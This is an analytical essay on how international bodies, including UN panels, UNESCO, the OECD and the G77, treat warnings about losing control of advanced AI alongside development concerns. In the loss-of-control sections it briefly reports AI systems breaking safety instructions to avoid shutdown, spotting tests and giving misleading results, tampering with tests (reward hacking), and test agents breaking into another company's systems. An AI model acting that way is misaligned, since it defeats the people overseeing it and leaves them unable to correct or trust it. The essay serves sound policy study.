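# How International Organisations Recast Superintelligence Risk as a Development Issue

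## What are the two accounts of AI risk, and who writes them into international texts?

International organisations began writing principles and declarations on artificial intelligence (AI) in the late 2010s. Most of these documents deal with discrimination, jobs, access to the technology and the gap between rich and poor countries. Over the same years, some computer scientists and philosophers warned that people could lose control of very capable AI systems. Some drafters left that warning out, while others included it in a broader phrase or placed it alongside the development agenda. That agenda is the UN's set of priorities on poverty, inequality, education, health and growth, which governments wrote down in 2015 as the Sustainable Development Goals. Drafters reframe a problem when they describe it as having a different cause, different victims or a different remedy.

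Two statements from July 2026 show the contrast. On 1 July the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a group of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly created in 2025, published its *Preliminary Report*. Its members wrote, "Reliable methods for retaining control over highly autonomous AI systems are lacking." Less than a week later, governments met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual UN meeting. Uruguay's delegation spoke there for the Group of 77 (G77), the main negotiating bloc of developing countries at the UN. The *Statement on Behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026) describes AI as "first and foremost, a development issue". The South Centre, an intergovernmental policy institute of developing countries, used nearly the same words in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026).

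Many of the Panel's members come from developing countries, and the summary that contains the sentence on control also covers unequal access, displaced workers and concentrated wealth. The two accounts therefore do not divide scientists from developing countries.

### The loss-of-control account

Loss of control means that AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot reliably correct or stop them. In misuse, by contrast, a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the Scientific Panel, distinguished the two when he said, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), that science cannot currently guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm, "either on its own or due to malicious users".

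The argument begins with the growing capability of AI systems. Much of the present concern is about agents, which are systems that plan and act towards a goal with little supervision, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. The Scientific Panel cited one study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months.

Developers train an AI system by rewarding behaviour that scores well, rather than writing its goals line by line. The behaviour that scores well can differ from what they want. For example, a system rewarded for passing a software test may learn to tamper with the test, which researchers call reward hacking. Misalignment is the general term for a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend.

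A mismatch alone is an ordinary engineering fault, which engineers can repair if somebody notices it and the system does not interfere. The account differs from older worries about unreliable software over these two conditions. The Panel described laboratory tests in which AI systems violated their safety instructions to avoid a shutdown. It also described leading systems as increasingly able to recognise a test and produce misleading results.

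If a capable system can evade correction, people may not get a second attempt, and the harm may be permanent. UN Secretary-General António Guterres made a similar point to governments in Geneva, telling them that "some lines, once crossed, cannot be uncrossed," according to the UN's *Setting the Scene* transcript.

Researchers can measure capability and have observed misaligned goals and deception in existing systems, but permanent, severe loss of control is an inference from those observations. In September 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a brief on an incident in which agents under test at the AI company OpenAI broke into systems at another company, Hugging Face. According to the brief, no human directed the individual steps. The Panel gave no probability or date for a severe loss of control.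 Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, argued that the Panel had treated a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery, and that existing rules on company liability would be enough to address it.

Even people who accept the account disagree about what "loss of control" means. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, compared definitions and found that some apply when people can no longer reliably direct a system, while others apply only when people have no clear path to regaining control. Some cover failures in today's systems, while others are limited to highly advanced or superintelligent AI. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, applies the term to an autonomous system that humans cannot reliably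 direct, constrain or stop. Almost any clause on human oversight in an international text looks like a response to the warning under a loose definition, but very few do under a strict one.

The vocabulary of superintelligence is much older than today's AI systems. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could outdo any person at every intellectual activity. Because this would include designing machines, each machine could design a better one, leading to what Good called an "intelligence explosion". He added the often-forgotten condition that the machine would have to be docile enough to tell its makers how to keep it under control. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, popularised the term "singularity" in a 1993 essay. It now means a hypothetical point at which self-improving AI makes change too fast for people to predict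 or steer. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought its title term into wide use. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all intellectual tasks, a higher bar than artificial general intelligence (AGI), which matches people across most of them. Bostrom argued that high intelligence does not ensure good goals, and that a system with almost any goal would have reason to resist being switched off.

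The argument no longer depends on superintelligence. The Scientific Panel mentioned the word in passing, as one of the meanings "AI" has acquired, and based its warning on agents that already exist. Searching UN documents for "superintelligence" alone would therefore miss much of the relevant material.

### The development account

The development account begins with ownership. According to the Panel, the United States had 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters in 2025, China had 15%, and all other countries together had 10%. Institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models that year, compared with 35 in China and 13 in the rest of the world. Private firms produced 91% of these models, so a few companies make many of the decisions about training data, safeguards and release.

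Countries outside this group can often use the products but lack the ability to build them, test them or set terms for them. This wider gap is the AI divide, an extension of the older "digital divide" in access to connections and devices. The Panel cited a UN estimate that 118 countries, most of them in the global South, take no part in the major discussions on governing AI.

Systems that a few countries build also work best for those countries, and this bias is already a safety problem. People speak more than 7,000 languages, but developers train and evaluate AI on a small fraction of them. Maria Ressa, the journalist who co-chairs the Panel with Bengio, gave delegates in Geneva an example from Tigrinya, a language that seven to nine million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. According to the United Nations transcript, she described machine translation that turned "smallpox"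 into "syphilis" and "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides".

The evidence for this account is most mixed on work. In the G77's statement of 8 April 2026, Uruguay asked the organisers of the Dialogue to include AI's effects on the labour market. The Scientific Panel reported a relative fall in employment of roughly 15% among American workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, but near-zero effects in Danish data. This suggests that the same technology can have different effects under different institutions. Most of the research covers rich countries, large firms and formal jobs, so it is a poor guide to economies where much of the work is informal.

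Countries also risk becoming dependent on foreign AI companies. A government that runs its hospitals or tax office on a foreign company's model is subject to that company's prices and relies on its safeguards and continued goodwill. The Panel warned that such countries may gain access to AI while "losing practical control" over standards, safeguards and fit with local needs. The South Centre added that developing countries could end up depending on foreign systems trained on their own national data. In its statement of 8 May 2026, the G77 said that developing countries must not remain "mere consumers" of AI.

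The usual remedy is capacity-building, which means training, infrastructure, funding and institutions that help a country use and govern a technology. The G77 and the South Centre also want technology transfer and a Global Fund on AI. Guterres told the Dialogue that private investment in AI infrastructure had approached half a trillion dollars in the previous year, while public investment in AI capacity for developing countries was "a rounding error".

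Both accounts are about control, which makes them easy to confuse. In the first, people everywhere lose control to an AI system, and the remedy is research, testing and limits on what developers may build or release. In the second, poorer countries lose control to foreign companies and governments, and the remedy is money, infrastructure and a say in the rules. Under both accounts, governments need to be able to examine models, whether to find a hidden goal or a dangerous mistranslation. The South Centre asked for this ability to "test, evaluate and verify" AI systems, but its stated purpose was to steer them towards sustainable development.

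### The bodies and their texts

The organisations that write these accounts into international documents differ in whom they represent and in what their words can oblige anyone to do.

| Body | Members | Mandate | Do its AI texts bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN General Assembly | 193 states | Any matter within the UN Charter | No. Its AI resolutions are recommendations |
| UNESCO | More than 190 states | Education, science, culture and communication | Its 2021 recommendation on AI ethics does not |
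| OECD | About 40 mostly high-income states | Economic policy and standards | Its 2019 AI principles do not |
| G77 | More than 130 developing states | Common positions in UN negotiations | No |
| Regional organisations | From 11 states (ASEAN) to 55 (African Union) | Regional integration, trade or rights | EU law binds its members. The Council of Europe's AI convention binds states that ratify it. The African Union's AI strategy and ASEAN's AI guide do not bind |

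Universal membership is the UN's main claim to authority over AI governance. Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance* points out that frameworks from the OECD, the G7, the G20 and the Council of Europe apply only to small groups of states. But working through the UN also brings in the UN's purposes, which include development. According to Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*, governments set up the Dialogue to advance the Sustainable Development Goals and close digital divides, so its agenda leaned towards development before anyone spoke.

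The kind of document matters as much as the body that issues it. Governments agree on the wording of a negotiated text, such as a resolution. According to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, which created both the Panel and the Dialogue, by consensus on 26 August 2025. Consensus means no state objected strongly enough to force a vote, and it favours phrases every state can tolerate. The United Nations took the Dialogue's discussion topics from that resolution, including "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI and "robust human oversight".

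Experts write expert texts in their own names, and governments do not approve each line. Members of the Scientific Panel serve in a personal capacity, and their report carries a disclaimer that it does not represent the views of the United Nations. But experts compromise too. Ressa told delegates that the 40 members had sought middle ground, and called the result "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". A warning that gets through such a process is probably milder than some of the experts wanted.

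A chairs' summary is the chairs' own account of what they heard at a meeting, and no government has to accept it. Global Partners Digital judged that this reduces the political weight of the Dialogue's summaries. It also leaves the chairs free to record awkward points. A coalition declaration is a common position that the members of a bloc agree among themselves before one of them reads it out, as Uruguay did for the G77 in 2026. Because outsiders have no say in the wording, a declaration is better evidence of what the bloc wants than a resolution that all 193 states had to accept.

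### Four treatments of a warning, and a test for reframing

Drafters who deal with AI risk can do four things with the warning about control:

- *Omission*: they leave it out. The South Centre gave the Dialogue seven priorities, and loss of control is not among them.
- *Absorption*: they fold it into a broader phrase. The Dialogue's co-chairs, in the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, listed as an area of convergence that AI's opportunities be "weighed against its risks", which could cover loss of control or almost anything else.
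- *Replacement*: they put another problem in its place. The G77 cited the Panel's report in July 2026, and the danger it took from the report was that AI would reinforce existing inequalities.
- *Pairing*: they name it beside a development aim or concern. Balaraman Ravindran, a Panel member, listed loss of control among unsolved problems in Geneva, and told delegates that missing data made failures especially hard to predict in the global South, in the United Nations transcript.

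These labels describe what a text says. Claiming that a text reframes a warning is stronger, because it implies that the drafters knew about the warning. Without that condition, every document on AI and poverty would count as evading a debate its drafters may never have joined.

Speaking for the G77 at the launch of the Dialogue on 25 September 2025, Iraq put the digital divide first and mentioned risk only in the phrase "manage risks". The Panel had not yet published anything, and Iraq did not refer to any warning about control. On that evidence, the G77 was describing its own problem, not recasting anyone else's. By July 2026 this had changed. The bloc cited the *Preliminary Report* by name, said that it confirmed many concerns of developing countries, and reported its findings on concentration and unequal capacity. It did not mention the finding on control, which is in the same executive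 summary. The July speech therefore passes the test for recasting, but the report had been public for only five days when the Dialogue opened, and the citation proves only that the drafters had the document, not that they debated that passage.

The G77's July speech calls "human oversight" essential, but this is weak evidence that the group was responding to the Panel. The phrase appears in a list with transparency, accountability and respect for international law, and that list closely follows the wording of resolution 79/325, which governments had adopted ten months before the Panel reported. Diplomats call such wording "agreed language", and negotiators reuse it because governments have already accepted it.

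When a text cites no sources, evidence of what its drafters knew has to come from elsewhere. Taking part in an earlier assessment is fairly good evidence. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) noted in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that the UN, the OECD, the EU and 29 countries each nominated an adviser to that report, a review of the science on general-purpose AI. The report includes loss of control among the risks, so these organisations had direct access to the warning by February 2026 at the latest. Publication alone is much weaker evidence. Good's essay had been in print for more than half a century when governments negotiated the first international AI standards, but that is not evidence that any of the negotiators had read it.

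## How did UNESCO and the OECD treat superintelligence in the first AI standards?

The OECD's member governments adopted their AI Principles in May 2019, and UNESCO's adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021. UNESCO's drafters knew of some form of the warning about superintelligence, because their May 2020 draft asked for continued research on the risks of "long-term AI" in order "to avoid catastrophic harms". By September the same experts had removed both phrases. The OECD's 2019 principles dealt with human control briefly and in general terms, but in 2024 its members added a clause on overriding, repairing and decommissioning AI systems.

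### UNESCO's starting point

UNESCO's text grew out of a preliminary study published in 2019 by its World Commission on the Ethics of Scientific Knowledge and Technology (COMEST), a group of independent advisers. Peter-Paul Verbeek, a philosopher on the commission, described the study at a session, according to a transcript from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. When the moderator asked about both immediate and long-term ethical challenges, Verbeek replied that the commission started from the idea of AI as "a technology of the mind", which affects how people think, understand the world and make choices. He linked this to UNESCO's fields of science, culture, education and communication.

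If AI matters because it shapes human thought, the obvious questions concern schools, languages and the news, and the risk of a machine that resists correction does not fit easily among them. UNESCO's *Toward a Draft Text of a Recommendation on the Ethics* (2020), a background paper for the drafters, repeated COMEST's view that the central issues lay in UNESCO's four fields, and that peace, sustainability, gender equality and the specific challenges for Africa also deserved attention. UNESCO's staff added that its "specific added value" included countering digital and knowledge divides and bringing the global South into the discussion.

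The paper opens with a question from John C. Havens, who led work on AI ethics at the engineers' association IEEE: "How will machines know what we value if we don't know it ourselves?" Misalignment researchers ask much the same question, but they also worry that a machine may not act on people's values even after people agree on them.

### How the reference to catastrophic harm disappeared

UNESCO's Director-General appointed an Ad Hoc Expert Group in March 2020, and its members wrote the *First Version of a Draft Text of a Recommendation on the Ethics* (2020) in about six weeks. Most of the draft, dated 15 May, concerns diversity, labour markets, education, culture, the environment and development. The experts addressed catastrophic harm in one sentence, at the end of the principle on safety and security, where they called for "strategic research" on the risks of "different approaches to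 realize long-term AI". They did not define long-term AI, which probably meant systems far more capable than those of 2020. These would include AGI and perhaps superintelligence, but neither term appears in the May version.

It is unclear who proposed the sentence, but at least one member of the group knew the argument well. The Chinese computer scientist Yi Zeng had helped draft the Beijing AI Principles of 2019, which call for continuous research on the potential risks of AGI and superintelligence. The group's preamble also cited IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design*, whose early editions had a chapter on the safety of both.

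UNESCO then gathered over 50,000 comments through an online survey, which more than 800 people and organisations answered, and through regional meetings and citizens' workshops, which about 1,000 people attended. Officials from across the UN system also read the May version and called it "a solid foundation" in the UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination's *Input to the UNESCO Ad Hoc Expert Group* (2020).

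The experts rewrote the text in August and early September. UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) kept the request for safety research but dropped the phrase "long-term AI" and referred only to the risks "of AI technologies" in general. Governments had not yet sent their written comments, so formal negotiation did not cause the deletion. Some officials may have objected earlier, at the regional meetings that UNESCO organised with host countries. Or the experts may have cut the undefined phrase only to simplify the text when they moved the sentence from the principles to a section on governance and merged it with others. Under the September draft, a government could satisfy the request by funding research on data leaks.

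The table follows this sentence and some related passages through to the adopted text.

| Subject | Experts, May 2020 | Experts, September 2020 | Governments, November 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research | On "long-term AI", "to avoid catastrophic harms" | On risks "of AI technologies" | Same scope, but companies should support it too |
| Long-term effects | AI could challenge humans' sense of "experience and consciousness", "but this is not yet the case" | "Experience and agency", without the caveat | Same as September |
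| Handing over control | People may "have to share control" | People may "have to rely on" AI | People may "choose to rely on" AI |
| Grave decisions | No specific rule | Humans decide on life and death | Humans also decide where effects are hard to reverse |
| Duty to poorer countries | No specific duty | "Obligation of solidarity" | "Responsibility of solidarity" |
| Scope | Features with "large international consensus" | Same as May | Issues "within UNESCO's mandate" |

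The experts also strengthened the safety section in one respect. In May they had asked for international standards with "measurable, testable levels of transparency", and in September they extended this request to safety, so that assessors could judge systems objectively. Somebody worried about loss of control might well value such standards more than a sentence about research. But the standards would help only if the people writing them decided to measure the relevant behaviour, and the September draft no longer included a reason to do so.

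### Why UNESCO set the long term aside

The only explicit reason for postponing a long-term concern is the May version's "this is not yet the case", which refers to AI's challenge to human consciousness and dignity, not to people being unable to stop a system. The experts dropped this caveat in September but kept the long-term concern, so UNESCO's governments adopted a sentence about how AI will affect people's understanding of themselves "in the long term".

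The rules on scope probably mattered more. Until September 2020 the experts limited themselves to features of AI on which there was "large international consensus". In 2020 even computer scientists had no consensus on AGI, so a strict reading would have excluded it. Governments later removed that condition and adopted the final text on 23 November 2021. The first paragraph of the published edition, UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), covers ethical issues only "to the extent that they are within UNESCO's mandate". Safety research is not obviously outside a mandate that includes science, but the wording allows any delegate who dislikes a topic to object on the grounds that it falls outside the mandate.

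UNESCO's idea of human oversight also left little room for the loss-of-control warning. In all three versions, oversight starts from the requirement that it must always be possible to attribute responsibility for an AI system to a person or a legal entity. The drafters accepted that people might hand over control in limited contexts, and added that the decision to do so "remains that of humans". In the loss-of-control account, a system evades correction without people ever making that decision, and the company that owns it may be fully liable and still unable to stop it. UNESCO's drafters had relied on an assumption similar to the later argument by Tucker, Dignum and Ericson that company liability is enough.

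According to UNESCO's principle on safety and security, "privacy-protective data access frameworks" and better training on good data will make AI safe. Better data would help with the Tigrinya mistranslations that Ressa cites, but much less with a system that has learned to tamper with its own tests.

### What governments changed

Government representatives negotiated the final wording in 2021. UNESCO's *Draft Text of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), dated 25 June, referred in its opening line to AI's "positive and negative impacts", where the experts had written only of its "impact". A comparison of the September draft with the adopted text does not support the view that governments simply weakened what the experts had sent them.

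After governments joined the process, the text gained several measures that people worried about advanced AI now ask for. It calls on developers to test systems before putting them on the market if those systems may threaten human rights. It also calls for protection of whistle-blowers, reserves decisions with irreversible effects for humans, and says that nobody should use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. It justifies these measures on human rights grounds. A developer following these rules would have to test a system that might discriminate, but not clearly one that might escape control.

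Governments strengthened some of the development provisions and weakened others. The adopted preamble cites the UN's 1986 Declaration on the Right to Development and its 2030 Agenda, neither of which the experts had listed. The experts had written that addressing risks "should not hamper innovation", and governments changed this to "innovation and development". But they also changed the "obligation" of solidarity with poorer countries to a "responsibility", and replaced an instruction to "regulate and intervene" against AI monopolies with milder language on competitive markets. They removed a call for an international legal framework, with special attention to low- and middle-income countries, from the chapter on development and cooperation. They also specified that they would apply the whole Recommendation "on a voluntary basis". This looks like general caution about commitments, and it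 weakened the development account more than the loss-of-control account, whose only sentence had already been removed.

The May version is a weak case of pairing, since the experts named catastrophic harm from advanced AI in a text mostly about rights, culture and inequality. The September draft and the adopted Recommendation are cases of absorption. The experts knew of the warning, so the change counts as reframing, though a modest one, because they made the danger more general rather than replacing it with another. Governments went slightly further by adding "inclusion and literacy" to the topics that deserve research money, in the same paragraph from which the experts had removed "catastrophic harms" a year earlier.

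### The OECD's principles and their revision

The OECD's 2019 Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence is far shorter, with five principles for people who build and use AI and five recommendations for governments. On control, OECD members asked for safeguards "such as capacity for human determination". On safety, they asked that systems function properly in normal use, foreseeable misuse and other adverse conditions. They also asked for AI that reduces "economic, social, gender and other inequalities", so both accounts were faintly present from the start.

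None of the five principles mentions AGI, superintelligence or loss of control. "Human determination" could cover loss of control, which would make the text a case of absorption, but the principles alone do not prove that the drafters had the warning in mind. Some people at the OECD certainly knew the debate. *Artificial Intelligence in Society*, a book the OECD published the following month, distinguished the narrow systems of the time from a hypothetical AGI.

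In November 2023 the OECD changed its definition of an AI system, replacing the 2019 phrase "human-defined objectives" with "explicit or implicit objectives", because a system can pick up objectives from its training data that nobody wrote down. The change matters because misalignment is hard to describe under a definition that assumes people set every objective. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and one of the best-known advocates of the loss-of-control account, co-wrote the OECD's public explanation of the change.

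OECD members revised the principles in May 2024, citing the arrival of general-purpose and generative AI. The new wording calls for mechanisms, "as appropriate", to ensure that AI systems can be "overridden, repaired, and/or decommissioned safely as needed" if they risk causing undue harm or show undesired behaviour. This is the nearest that either standard comes to loss of control, but it still absorbs that risk into a broader concern with faulty or harmful systems. The members did not say why a system might need overriding, so the clause covers a faulty loan-scoring program as well as a deceptive agent. Above all, they assumed that an override would work, although the Scientific Panel's 2026 account of systems that broke safety instructions to avoid a shutdown suggests that this is the hardest part to achieve.

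### The OECD's reports on future AI

The OECD's experts could be more direct than its members. Russell co-chaired the OECD's Expert Group on AI Futures. In November 2024, the OECD published *Assessing Potential Future Artificial Intelligence Risks, Benefits and Policy Imperatives*, which combined the group's views with a review of research. The paper selected ten priority benefits, ten priority risks and ten policy priorities from longer lists.

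Loss of control does not have its own heading among the ten risks, but two of its possible causes do: inadequate methods of aligning AI objectives with human preferences and values, and a race between developers who invest too little in safety. The same list includes sophisticated cyberattacks, concentrated power, and worse inequality or poverty within and between countries. It therefore pairs loss of control with development concerns, and the experts evidently saw no need to choose between them. The policy priorities include "red lines" that AI developers and users must not cross, clearer liability rules and more investment in AI safety. The list is weaker evidence of how much the experts feared a permanent loss of control, because a person can rank alignment highly on account of everyday failures and still think catastrophe very unlikely.

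The OECD's later work has focused more on measurement. Its AI Capability Indicators, published in June 2025, compare AI with human ability in nine areas, including language, problem solving, social interaction and robotics. Each area has five levels, and the top level corresponds to full human ability. The OECD placed the systems of late 2024 mostly at levels two and three, but those ratings are now badly out of date. The scale has no level for superintelligence because the indicators come from a project on skills and education, for which a scale ending at human ability makes sense.

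In 2026 the OECD followed this with *Exploring Possible AI Trajectories through 2030*, which describes four scenarios, in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. In the fastest, AI matches or surpasses people across most cognitive abilities by 2030. A forecast of capability is only the first step in the argument about control, but the paper gave economic ministries an official document that treated something like AGI as an ordinary planning case. The limit to matters of "large international consensus" in UNESCO's 2020 drafting would probably have ruled out such a scenario.

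### Why the two organisations diverged

Differences in membership are the obvious explanation. Almost every country belongs to UNESCO, while the OECD has a small, mostly rich membership. The United States, home to most of the leading AI developers, left UNESCO at the end of 2018 and did not return until 2023, so it had no vote on the Recommendation. Delegations from countries without such companies had good reason to concentrate on access, language and culture. The organisations' mandates also help explain the difference. The OECD is an economic organisation that already sets guidelines for multinational companies, so it can discuss how a product should shut down more easily than UNESCO can.

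The OECD's 2019 principles and UNESCO's 2021 recommendation were fairly similar. Both called for human oversight in general terms and mentioned inequality, and neither named loss of control. Most of the divergence dates from 2023 onwards, after ChatGPT had brought general-purpose AI to ministers' attention. The OECD revised its principles in 2024, while UNESCO moved on to helping governments carry out its recommendation, which was finished a year before ChatGPT's release. I suspect timing explains more of the difference than membership does.

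UNESCO's experts included a version of the superintelligence warning in their May 2020 draft, before any comparable sentence appeared in the OECD's principles, so ignorance explains little of the difference between the two organisations. The OECD had the advantage of a standing expert group whose job was to think about future AI, and one of the warning's main proponents co-chaired it. UNESCO's expert group had only one text to write and finished its part in September 2020.

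### What each organisation set up

UNESCO's main practical tool is the Readiness Assessment Methodology. The experts introduced the idea in September 2020, noting that countries would start from very different positions, and governments kept it. UNESCO offers it to "interested" member states. Since 2023, dozens of governments have used it to review their laws, institutions, infrastructure, education and research, usually with a local team, and to draw up recommendations. This is useful capacity-building, because a ministry needs to know its own gaps in data protection or technical staff before it can supervise an AI company.

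The assessment examines a country, though, and under the loss-of-control account someone has to examine the model itself. UNESCO's Ethical Impact Assessment comes closer because it examines particular systems, and the Recommendation calls for external review as part of it. But it is mainly a tool for public authorities that are buying or using AI, and by that stage the developer has already trained the system and, in most cases, released it. Member states also report to UNESCO on what they have done, generally every four years, which is slow for this technology.

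The OECD built its tools around events and companies. Its AI Incidents Monitor, launched in 2023, collects news reports of harm involving AI. In 2024 the OECD defined an "incident" as an event in which an AI system leads to harm, and a "hazard" as one that could plausibly lead to harm. Hazards are the important category for loss of control, where most of the useful evidence comes from near misses. For example, a system's failed attempt to copy itself during a test causes no harm but is still a hazard. In February 2025 the OECD proposed a common format for incident reports with 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory. Because the monitor relies on news reports, it will still miss events that companies keep private.

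The OECD also runs a reporting system for AI developers under the Hiroshima Process, a G7 initiative that produced a code of conduct for advanced AI in 2023. The first companies to report, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, published their answers in April 2025. Under the code, developers are meant to consider the risk of models "self-replicating" or training other models, which is far more specific than anything in the UNESCO or OECD standards. Reporting is voluntary, and the companies describe their own practices.

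## What happened to loss of control in UN texts from 2021 to 2025?

UN officials and their expert advisers warned of catastrophic or uncontrollable AI several times between 2021 and 2025. Governments were much less direct. Their main texts on civilian AI in those years were three General Assembly resolutions and the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 agreement on internet access, data and AI. Governments came closest to that warning in the Compact, where they mentioned "new risks for humanity".

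| Text | Origin and support | Wording closest to the warning | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Our Common Agenda*, September 2021 | Secretary-General | "Extreme, catastrophic and existential risks", in a passage on global risks in general | Absorption |
| Security Council meeting, July 2023 | Convened by the United Kingdom; no agreed text | "Potentially catastrophic and existential risks" (Guterres) | Pairing |
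| Advisory Body's final report, September 2024 | 39 experts, by "majority consensus" | "Uncontrollable or uncontainable AI systems" | Pairing, with action postponed |
| Resolution 78/265, March 2024 | United States; more than 120 co-sponsors; no vote | "Accidents and compound threats from malicious actors" | Absorption |
| Resolution 78/311, July 2024 | China; more than 140 sponsors; no vote | "Potential risks and challenges" | Replacement |
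| Global Digital Compact, September 2024 | Drafts by Sweden and Zambia; no vote on the Compact itself | "New risks for humanity" | Absorption |
| Resolution 79/325, August 2025 | Drafts by Costa Rica and Spain; no vote | "Opportunities, risks and impacts" | Absorption |

### From *Our Common Agenda* to the Security Council

Guterres published *Our Common Agenda*, his plan for reviving international cooperation, in September 2021. He called for an effort to define the extreme, catastrophic and existential risks that humanity faces, and proposed that the UN report on global risks regularly. He discussed AI elsewhere in the plan, suggesting that a future Global Digital Compact could promote regulation to keep AI "aligned with shared global values".

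Guterres did not connect the two passages, so the Compact's negotiators received AI as one item on a digital agenda, alongside internet access and data protection. If he had listed AI among the global risks, diplomats who work on disasters and emergencies might have taken it up instead.

On 18 July 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Security Council's first meeting on AI that the technology's creators had warned of "potentially catastrophic and existential risks". In the same speech, he said that AI could "turbocharge global development" and welcomed calls for a new UN body modelled on agencies such as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities.

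Yi Zeng, who had helped draft UNESCO's recommendation, told the Council that AI carried a risk of human extinction. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, argued that governments could not leave the technology to private developers. China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, said the world had to keep AI from becoming a runaway horse. Russia's representative doubted that the Council was the right place for the discussion. The members did not negotiate a text, so they did not need wording that both China and Russia could accept.

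### The Advisory Body and its survey

In October 2023 Guterres appointed the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, with 39 members from 33 countries, according to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*. Its members included Yi Zeng; Jaan Tallinn, a Skype engineer who funds research on existential risk; Mira Murati, then chief technology officer of OpenAI; and Virginia Dignum, who later co-wrote the criticism of the Scientific Panel with Tucker and Ericson.

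The Body's interim report of December 2023 listed seven functions that international institutions might need to perform, starting with scientific assessment and ending with monitoring risks, coordinating emergency responses and enforcing norms. The Body also proposed sorting risks by who is vulnerable to them.

*Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the final report of the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, kept the interim report's approach of classifying risks by who or what they could harm. It explains that this moves attention from "what" a risk is to "who" is at risk and "where". Its list covers risks to individuals, politics and society, the economy and the environment, including discrimination, dependence on foreign technology and the underuse of AI. The list has no separate entry for a system that evades its operators. The approach suits harms that fall on some people more than others,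 but it is little help with a danger that threatens everyone.

The members clearly knew of the warning. They wrote that nobody understands AI's inner workings well enough to control its outputs fully. They also reported meeting people who feared "even extinction", with a footnote to the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement, in which AI researchers and company leaders called extinction risk a global priority. On that evidence, the vulnerability list reframed the warning.

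The UN's technology envoy surveyed experts for the Body between 13 and 25 May 2024. The 348 respondents, from 68 countries, rated on a five-point scale how concerned they were that each of 14 kinds of harm would become "substantially more serious and/or widespread" within 18 months.

The survey option closest to loss of control was "unintended autonomous actions by AI systems", which excluded autonomous weapons and gave loss of human control over autonomous agents as an example. About 42% of respondents were concerned or very concerned about it, ranking it 13th of the 14 options. Only unintended interactions among several AI systems ranked lower, at about 38%. Damage to information integrity ranked first at 78%, followed by military use of AI by states at 75% and inequality from unequal control of the technology at 74%.

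The result is weak evidence about how experts saw loss of control over the longer term. The survey covered only the 18 months to November 2025, so a person who expected a catastrophe in 2035 could still tick "not concerned". It also measured concern that a harm would grow, but not how bad the harm could become. The respondents were not a random sample of AI experts, because the envoy's office invited its own contacts and the Body's, then added people from under-represented regions.

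Half of the respondents were nationals of the UN's Western European and Others Group, which includes the United States, Canada and Australia. They gave unintended autonomous action an average of 2.95 out of 5, their lowest score for any harm. Respondents from the rest of the world averaged 3.28, and those from Africa, Latin America and the Asia-Pacific region each averaged about 3.3. Non-Western experts were more worried about most of the 14 harms, but the gap was second largest for this one. If development concerns displaced loss of control in UN texts, it was not because experts from developing countries were less worried about it.

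### Why the Body did not recommend an agency

The terms of reference allowed the Body to make detailed recommendations on a new international agency for AI. Its members proposed a scientific panel, a policy dialogue, an exchange for technical standards, a network of training centres, a global fund, a framework for data and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat. They decided against an agency with powers to monitor, verify and enforce.

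Their main reasons were political and practical. They wrote that the case for such an agency "has not been made thus far", that governments had little interest in an expensive new organisation, and that they had considered what the UN could achieve within a year. They had also chosen to focus on near-term risks and opportunities, and an agency meant to prevent dangers that have not yet appeared is hardest to justify on that timescale.

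The members also doubted the comparison with nuclear energy. Under the IAEA's bargain, states accept safeguards against weapons and receive help with peaceful nuclear power. This combines safety and development, and the Body discussed a similar arrangement for AI, with shared research and benefits "as part of the bargain". But nuclear technology depends on specific materials and expensive facilities that are hard to hide. The Body considered AI too widely spread across industries and states for the same kind of control.

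This argument is hard to reconcile with another passage in the report. When the members argued for a global fund, they pointed out that none of the world's top 100 computing clusters capable of training large models was in a developing country. Inspectors could find and count such clusters. The Body's doubt is more justified for trained models, because people can copy them and run them elsewhere.

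The members then listed conditions under which governments might reconsider. One was the prospect of somebody developing "uncontrollable or uncontainable" systems. Another was the use of systems that nobody could trace to a person, company or state. A third was any sign of emerging superintelligence, which they said the systems of 2024 did not show. They added that if governments waited for a threat to emerge, any response could come too late.

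The proposal did not say who would decide whether a condition had been met. It recommended that the scientific panel commission research on the question, and left any decision to begin a formal process to governments. The word "prospect" is also vague, so someone convinced by the Scientific Panel's 2026 statement on the lack of reliable control methods could argue that the first condition has already been met, while a government opposed to an agency could wait for an actual disaster.

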